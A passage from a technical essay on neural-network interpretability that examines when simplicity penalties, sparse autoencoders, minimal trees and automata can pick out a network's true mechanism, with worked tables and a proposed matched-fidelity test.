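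A score that fails the control therefore gives no evidence of the training that the control removed, though the information may still be present. Passing doesn't prove that an explanation is right either, and the paper calls this kind of check "a low bar". Suppose the surrogates in the running example are scored by how well they predict the values that the network was trained to output. Surrogates of random networks would nearly always score worse than (0, 2), so (0, 2) would pass. But (2, 0) has the same outputs on all the data, so it would get the same score and pass too.

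The same applies inside a network. Both accounts of how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT licence come from the trained model, so even if both did better than a random network, that would not show which is correct. A random network also isn't a neutral comparison for a claim about one feature, because the trained network may have learned something other than what the feature's label describes.

### When background knowledge counts as evidence

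Some people would object that analysts should use what they know. Scientists choosing between theories that fit equally well consider which is more believable, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts prior beliefs about explanations, including beliefs based on related studies. Ignoring background knowledge can also lead to mistakes. The person who accepted the jump in income at age 38 would have benefited from using more of it, while a survey participant who did use it asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?"

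This objection is right, but knowledge of the world is weaker evidence than knowledge of the network. An engineer who knows that the network's weights on $x_1$ are zero can reject (2, 0) immediately. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness because anyone who understood the model wouldn't need an explanation, but a person can understand part of a model and still need an explanation of the rest. A network trained on good data will often use the features that matter in the world, so an explanation that includes those features is somewhat more likely to be true. Knowing which features matter helps much less when an analyst is checking whether the network has learned something it shouldn't have. The law students in the bail study trusted explanations with the features they expected, though the classifier ignored two of those features.

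Either kind of knowledge leads to confirmation bias when an analyst uses it to choose which results to report and then presents those results as independent support. For example, suppose an analyst gives a story a 50% chance of being true before fitting anything. Each setting shows the story with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, and the settings are again independent.

| What the analyst does | Chance that the story is true |
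|---|---|
| Chooses one setting in advance, and it shows the story | 80% |
| Tries up to ten settings and reports only that one showed the story | 53% |
| Reports that four settings didn't show it and the fifth did | 1.5% |

In the first row, the result is four times as likely if the story is true, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1. In the second, the analyst would almost certainly find the story if it were true, but would also find it 89% of the time if it were false, so finding it barely raises the probability above the original 50%. In the third, the analyst reports all the results of the same search, and together they are strong evidence against the story. The figures would be less extreme if the settings tended to give the same result. They are also based on the assumption that a setting usually returns the story when it is true, but only three of the ten settings in the running example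 returned the correct surrogate.

All three rows begin with the same 50%, so background knowledge doesn't explain their differences. In the second row, the analyst counted the expected result and dropped the others. An analyst can avoid this by stating the expectation before fitting, reporting every setting tried, and checking expected results as thoroughly as surprising ones.

These rules matter less while an analyst is only looking for ideas. The dead-salmon paper exempts exploratory work from its tests, and Wang and colleagues say explanations should propose hypotheses for stricter methods to confirm. An analyst may therefore choose (2, 0) because it looks right, provided the next step is a test it could fail. In the running example, a single query at (1, 0) is enough for that test.

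## When the simplest surrogate matches the network's mechanism

A penalty on complexity amounts to an assumption about the network. When the assumption is true, the penalty can select the correct surrogate from infinitely many that fit equally well. In the running example, when the two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, the lasso returns (0, 2), which is correct because the network uses only one input. Ridge regression would give the correct surrogate for a network that used both inputs equally.

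McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that data rarely determine a mechanism without such assumptions. Anyone who claims a mechanism should therefore state the assumptions, test the claim in conditions that separate the alternatives, or report which alternatives remain. McCormick writes about scientific discovery, but the advice also applies to surrogates. An analyst can easily note that a lasso surrogate is correct if the network uses few inputs, but it is harder to find out whether the network does use few inputs.

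### Does training make simple surrogates likelier?

One argument for simple surrogates is that training tends to produce simple networks, so a simple account of a network is more likely to be true. If two surrogates $g_1$ and $g_2$ match the network's outputs equally well, those outputs don't favour either, and

$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid \text{outputs})}{P(g_2 \mid \text{outputs})} = \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)},$$

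where $P(g)$ is the probability that training produces a network that works as $g$ describes. The argument therefore depends entirely on what training favours. If every extra leaf halved $P(g)$, the four-leaf XOR tree would be 16 times as probable as the eight-leaf one. But the training of a neural network doesn't involve counting leaves.

The running example shows how much the measure of simplicity matters. Suppose $x_1$ is a copy of $x_2$ recorded 1.1 times as large, and the network is itself a linear model that somebody trained on these data. Ridge regression and the lasso, with faint penalties, return the same two surrogates however the network was trained:

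| How the network was trained | Its weights | Ridge surrogate, (1.00, 0.90) | Lasso surrogate, (1.82, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent from zero | (1.00, 0.90) | correct | wrong |
| Each weight built as $u^2 - v^2$, from tiny starting values | (1.80, 0.02) | wrong | nearly correct |
| On other data, in which the inputs differ | (0, 2) | wrong | wrong |

In the first two rows, training favoured a simple solution, meaning one with a small sum of squares in the first row and a small sum of absolute values in the second. The penalty gives the right answer when it measures simplicity the same way training does. An analyst who knows how the network was trained can sometimes choose a matching penalty, but for a large network nobody can write down the measure that training favours.

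The mismatch is often worse when the surrogate is a different kind of model from the network. A network can compute the majority vote of five binary inputs with a single unit and five equal weights, which is about as simple as a network gets. The smallest decision tree that computes it exactly has 20 leaves, so the same function scores as complex under a leaf penalty.

The argument also requires training to favour simple mechanisms, not just simple functions. The two perfect XOR trees represent the same function, so a preference for simple functions can't favour one over the other. That preference could help choose between (0, 2) and (2, 0), because these differ whenever $x_1 \neq x_2$.

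### When the lasso finds the right features

For linear models, statisticians know fairly exactly when the assumption behind the lasso leads to the right features. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, call their requirement the Irrepresentable Condition. Let $C_{11}$ hold the covariances among the inputs that the true model uses, $C_{21}$ the covariances between the unused inputs and the used ones, and $s$ the signs of the true weights. The condition is

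$$\big|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,s\,\big| < 1 \quad \text{for every unused input.}$$

To check the condition, one predicts each unused input from the used ones by linear regression, flips the sign of each coefficient whose input has a negative weight in the true model, and adds up the coefficients. Each sum must lie between −1 and 1. Zhao and Yu prove that, apart from borderline cases, the lasso reliably finds the right features in large samples if the condition holds, and that no choice of $\lambda$ makes it reliable otherwise.

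The condition accounts for all the lasso results in the earlier examples:

| Network | Unused input | Sum | Lasso surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_2$ | exact copy of $x_2$ | 1 | tied |
| $2x_2$ | copy recorded 1.1 times as large | 1.1 | wrong |
| $2x_2$ | copy recorded 0.9 times as large | 0.9 | correct |
| $2x_2$ | correlation of 0.99 with $x_2$ | 0.99 | correct |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$ | 1.41 | wrong |
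| $x_1 - x_2$ | $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | correct |

The last two rows have the same inputs and differ only in the sign of one weight in the network. Zhao and Yu's example also changes only the sign of one weight. It has two independent inputs and a third, $x_3 = \tfrac23 x_1 + \tfrac23 x_2 + \tfrac13 e$, where $e$ is independent noise. When the true weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2 and 3, the sum is 4/3, and the lasso selects $x_3$ before the other two and never drops it. When the weights are −2 and 3, the sum is 0 and the lasso can exclude $x_3$.

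The failure is especially awkward for surrogates, because in this example an analyst would do better with no penalty. A network's outputs contain no noise, and $e$ prevents $x_3$ from being an exact combination of the other inputs, so ordinary least squares returns exactly (2, 3, 0). With a small lasso penalty, the result is

$$(2 - 1.5\lambda,\; 3 - 1.5\lambda,\; 1.5\lambda),$$

or (1.85, 2.85, 0.15) for $\lambda = 0.1$. The penalty shrinks the two correct weights, and the lasso uses $x_3$ to make up for part of the loss. A reader who interprets every nonzero weight as a feature the network uses will be misled by a penalty whose purpose was to remove unused features.

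Zhao and Yu tested how strict the condition is by generating 1,000 random covariance matrices for each of several sizes, assuming that all the true weights were positive.

| Share of inputs used | 8 inputs | 32 inputs | 256 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 100% | 83.1% | 19.5% |
| 1/4 | 72.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 33.8% | 1.3% | 0% |

These percentages are only a rough guide because real data don't come from random matrices, but they suggest that the lasso is much safer when the network uses very few inputs.

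An analyst can't check the condition without knowing which inputs the network uses, which is what the surrogate was supposed to reveal. However, Zhao and Yu also give a stricter condition that an analyst can check knowing only an upper limit on the number of used inputs. If the network uses at most $q$ standardised inputs and all correlations are below $1/(2q-1)$ in size, the lasso works. The correlation limit is 1 for one used input but falls to 0.11 for five, which few real tables would meet. This assumes a linear network. For a non-linear one, the theorem describes at most which features the best linear surrogate uses.

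### When sparse coding has one dictionary

An SAE has to find the dictionary as well as the weights, so uniqueness requires more assumptions. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) suppose that each data point is $y = Aa$, where $A$ is a dictionary of $m$ directions and the code $a$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. They also assume that no two such codes give the same data point. If the data are varied enough, any dictionary of $m$ directions that reproduces them exactly with such codes must then be the same as $A$, apart from the order and scale of its directions.

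The reason is clearest for small $k$. With $k = 1$, each data point lies along one feature's direction, so the rival dictionary needs an entry along each of these directions. With $k = 2$, the points that combine features 1 and 2 span a plane, and so do the points that combine features 1 and 3. The two planes meet in a line along feature 1's direction.

This picture also explains two failures from the earlier sections. In the example of three colours and three shapes, the features don't vary in strength, so the blue squares are all the same point and don't fill out a plane. A dictionary with an entry for each combination therefore fits just as well. In absorption, "short" never occurs without "starts with S", so the data contain only one plane that includes the "short" direction, the one for that pair. The data determine this plane but not the direction of "short" within it.

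Hillar and Sommer show that $k+1$ random examples of each combination of $k$ features are enough, or $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ in all for $m$ features. For four features with two active, that is 18 examples. For the simulated network with 50 features and 11 active, it is about 450 billion, and for an SAE with 32,768 latents and 32 active, it is more than $10^{110}$. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so fewer examples may be enough in practice. But language will never contain every combination of its features, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to language models.

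Later results relax some of the conditions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) allows noise and shows that the error in the dictionary grows at most in proportion to the noise. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown, and identifies the smallest set that accounts for the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are optimal for a large enough SAE when features become so rare that almost every input has only one, provided that the features' directions don't overlap positively. This level of sparsity is close to the $k = 1$ case, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated an L0 of about 200 for one layer of Gemma-2-2b.

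Most of these proofs assume that each data point really is a combination of a few features. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) called this assumption unrealistic in earlier work and looked for conditions that could tolerate exceptions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a condition that analysts can measure on a trained SAE. For any two inputs, they take all the latents active on either one and check that every code $z$ built from those latents satisfies

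$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

where $D$ is the dictionary and $\delta$ is small. This means that latents used together must be nearly perpendicular. With enough variety in which latents occur together, the condition makes independently trained SAEs approximately agree. The paper treats such agreement between runs as a prerequisite for finding the true features, since SAEs that disagree can't all be right.

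### Minimal automata and minimal trees

For deterministic finite automata, the simplest model of a given behavior is always unique. Such an automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a finite number of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. The set of strings that an automaton accepts is called a regular language. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that every regular language has exactly one automaton with the fewest states, apart from the names of those states.

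The proof groups the possible beginnings of a string. Two beginnings belong to the same group if adding the same continuation to both always gives strings that are both in the language or both outside it. A correct automaton must be in different states after reading beginnings from different groups, because otherwise it would misclassify some string. The smallest automaton therefore has one state for each group, and the groups also determine its transitions. The language of strings with an even number of 1s has two groups, one for beginnings with an even number of 1s and one for beginnings with an odd number.

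Suppose a researcher fits automata to three networks that all recognise this language perfectly:

- One network keeps track of whether the count of 1s is even or odd.
- Another keeps the remainder after dividing the count by 4, so it has four states.
- A third is a transformer that reads strings of limited length. It adds up the 1s at the final position, checks whether the total is even, and never stores a running state.

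The smallest automaton is the same for all three networks because it depends only on which strings a network accepts. It describes the two-state network's mechanism exactly. Its description of the four-state network is correct but coarse, since merging equivalent states turns any automaton for the language into the smallest one. It doesn't describe any step of the transformer's computation. A unique minimal form therefore gives one smallest description of the behaviour, but several mechanisms can produce that behaviour.

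Minimal trees aren't always unique, as the two four-leaf XOR trees showed. Finding one is still useful, because a minimal tree leaves out features that don't affect the output. Vidal and Ferry review methods that shrink a model while guaranteeing the same output on every input, mostly for ensembles of trees. For example, Vidal and Schiffer's "born-again" trees (2020) replace an ensemble with the smallest equivalent tree. A method by Emine and others (2025) removes trees from an ensemble, searches for an input on which the smaller ensemble disagrees with the original, adds that input as a constraint, and repeats until no such input exists.

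A guarantee that a surrogate matches the network on all inputs is much stronger than high fidelity on a sample, but it still covers only outputs. For every input, the surrogate $2x_2$ exactly matches the output of the network that first computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, but it omits both steps.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how many mechanisms are consistent with a given behaviour. They trained networks small enough that they could list all or nearly all candidate explanations. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

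They searched in two ways. In the first, they started from the network and looked for circuits, which are subsets of neurons and connections that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with its activations. In the second, they started from algorithms, writing XOR as a logical formula and looking for neurons that could hold the formula's intermediate values.

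To test such a placement, they ran the network on one input but replaced a neuron's activation with its value from another input. They made the same replacement in the formula and compared the outputs. A formula counts as aligned if the outputs agree for every pair of inputs and every intermediate value.

| | Main XOR network | Second XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
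| Formulas tested | 2 | 56 |
| Formulas aligned with the network | 2 | 4 |
| Placements of those formulas | 159 | 12 |

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Both numbers fell as networks were trained on more logic gates at once, up to about four, possibly because a network with more to compute has fewer spare neurons. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

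Méloux and colleagues say that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. Their detailed results for the second network support this, with one qualification. The two shortest aligned formulas are

$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\big).$$

These are the same algorithm with some values negated, and they use the same neurons. The other two aligned formulas repeat a step and are longer. Requiring the fewest gates therefore leaves arguably one algorithm, but it doesn't determine where the algorithm is, because either of two neurons could hold $A \vee B$.

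Simplicity is less useful for choosing among circuit interpretations. One sparse circuit in this network has 24 interpretations that all use the same neurons and connections, so circuit size can't rank them. Choosing the simplest formula doesn't single one out either, because the same formula appears with the roles of two neurons exchanged. In one interpretation, the first neuron computes NAND (not both inputs are 1) and the second computes NOR (neither is 1), while in the other the first computes NOR and the second computes NAND.

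Both readings are possible because the gate assigned to a neuron depends on where Méloux and colleagues set the cut-off between 0 and 1. A cut-off of −0.003 makes the first neuron a NAND gate, and one of 0.321 makes it a NOR gate. These values suggest that each neuron's activation falls as more inputs are 1, with separate levels for none, one and two. If so, the two readings conflict mainly because the method allows only binary gates, and a description in terms of levels would cover both. Some of the thousands of explanations may therefore be partial descriptions of one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues note that their networks are tiny, and they leave open whether larger models have the same problem.

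### Description length and explanatory virtues

Other researchers have proposed broader selection rules than a count of gates or active features. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, suggest choosing an SAE by how briefly it allows someone to communicate the network's activations. This applies the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the surrogate $g$ with the smallest total

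$$\text{bits to describe } g \;+\; \text{bits to describe the data with the help of } g.$$

The rule corrects a weakness of plain sparsity. A wider dictionary can use fewer active latents, but identifying each one takes about one more bit every time the dictionary doubles in size. On images of handwritten digits, the rule favoured latents for line segments over both tiny fragments and whole memorised digits.

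However, the length of a description depends on the code. In the example with three colours and three shapes, suppose each dictionary direction takes 1,000 bits to describe.

| Dictionary | How the code names active latents | Bits for the dictionary | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six latents, two active | any two of the six | 6,000 | 3.9 |
| Six latents, two active | one colour and one shape | 6,000 | 3.2 |
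| Nine latents, one active | any one of the nine | 9,000 | 3.2 |

If the code allows any pair of latents, the nine-latent dictionary gives the shorter description once there are more than about 4,100 inputs. If the code is designed for one colour and one shape, the six-latent dictionary is always shorter. The analyst has to choose the code, and choosing one designed for colours and shapes assumes the answer in advance. Even with a good code, description length measures only how compactly the dictionary describes the activations, not how the next layer uses them.

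*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists simplicity as one of several explanatory virtues, drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science. The others include accuracy, unifying separate facts and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details would spoil it. By this standard every surrogate in the running example is poor, because an analyst can move weight from one input to the other without losing fidelity on the data. That is a helpful warning, but it doesn't give a reason to prefer the correct surrogate.

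The virtues can also conflict. The per-layer account of the MIT licence unifies more, because it draws on the model's general handling of verb lists, but the cross-layer account, a memorised lookup, is simpler. Someone has to decide how much each virtue counts, and the more freedom they have, the closer they come to choosing whichever account seems plausible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a clear definition of simplicity as future work.

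### A test at matched fidelity

An analyst cannot use any of these rules to determine whether the rule's own assumption holds for a particular network. But the analyst can identify which claims depend on that assumption by using the following test, which combines checks from the earlier sections.

To compare surrogates at matched fidelity, the analyst chooses the inputs, a fidelity score and a tolerance, and lists the claims the surrogate is meant to support, such as "the network uses $x_1$". Matching fidelity rules out the possibility that surrogates differ because one fits worse. Matching can be hard. For example, lowering the L0 of an SAE usually raises its error, and enlarging the dictionary to bring the error back down can itself change the features. The analyst then has to vary the dictionary size separately as well, or accept a wider tolerance.

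**Change one setting at a time and record which claims change.** Three settings in the running example give the following results:

| Claim | Ridge, (1, 1) | Lasso adjusting $w_1$ first, (2, 0) | Lasso adjusting $w_2$ first, (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising both inputs by 1 raises the output by 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| The network uses $x_1$ | yes | yes | no |
| The network uses $x_2$ | yes | no | yes |

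McCormick counts a question as identified when every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. Only the first claim meets that standard here, because it follows from $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. Fidelity alone can't support a claim that changes with the settings. Even if a claim stays the same across settings, it may be false because they share a bias, just as runs with different seeds can produce the same wrong dictionary.

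Changing one setting at a time also misses effects that depend on a combination of settings. An analyst who starts from ridge regression and reverses the order of the columns will see no change and may conclude that the order is harmless, even though with the lasso it determines which input gets all the weight.

**Repeating the procedure on networks with known mechanisms** can show that a setting produces false claims, as the hand-built XOR network did for cross-layer transcoders. Success is less informative, because the known network may happen to satisfy the assumption behind the penalty. For example, with the extra column $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$, the lasso recovers the mechanism of a network that computes $x_1 - x_2$ but not of one that computes $x_1 + x_2$. The test networks should therefore include some that violate the assumption behind each penalty. A method that passes on all of them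 may still fail on a large trained network, whose mechanism could be of a different kind. A random network would not work for this test, because it has no known mechanism to recover.

**Comparing predictions on unusual inputs** can eliminate surrogates that describe the wrong function, provided the question is also about the network's behaviour on those inputs. The best inputs are those on which the surrogates disagree most, such as (1, 0) in the running example. For trees and other simple models, a search like the one for shrinking ensembles can find an input on which they disagree or prove that none exists. Comparing slopes, as in Jacobian matching, is a similar test close to the data. None of these comparisons can separate surrogates that agree everywhere, such as the two XOR trees.

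The most direct test of mechanism among these steps is to **compare the effects of interventions**. The analyst changes an intermediate value inside the network, makes the corresponding change in each surrogate, and compares the outputs. This works only if the surrogate has parts that correspond to parts of the network. The surrogate $2x_2$ has no counterpart to the intermediate value $x_1 + x_2$, so it can't predict the effect of changing that value.

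Passing these tests doesn't guarantee a unique answer either, since four formulas passed all of them on the second network of Méloux and colleagues. But in all 12 placements, the same neuron in the first hidden layer holds $A \wedge B$ or its negation. An analyst could report that part of the mechanism with much more confidence than any one of the four formulas, and add that $A \vee B$ could be in either of two neurons.
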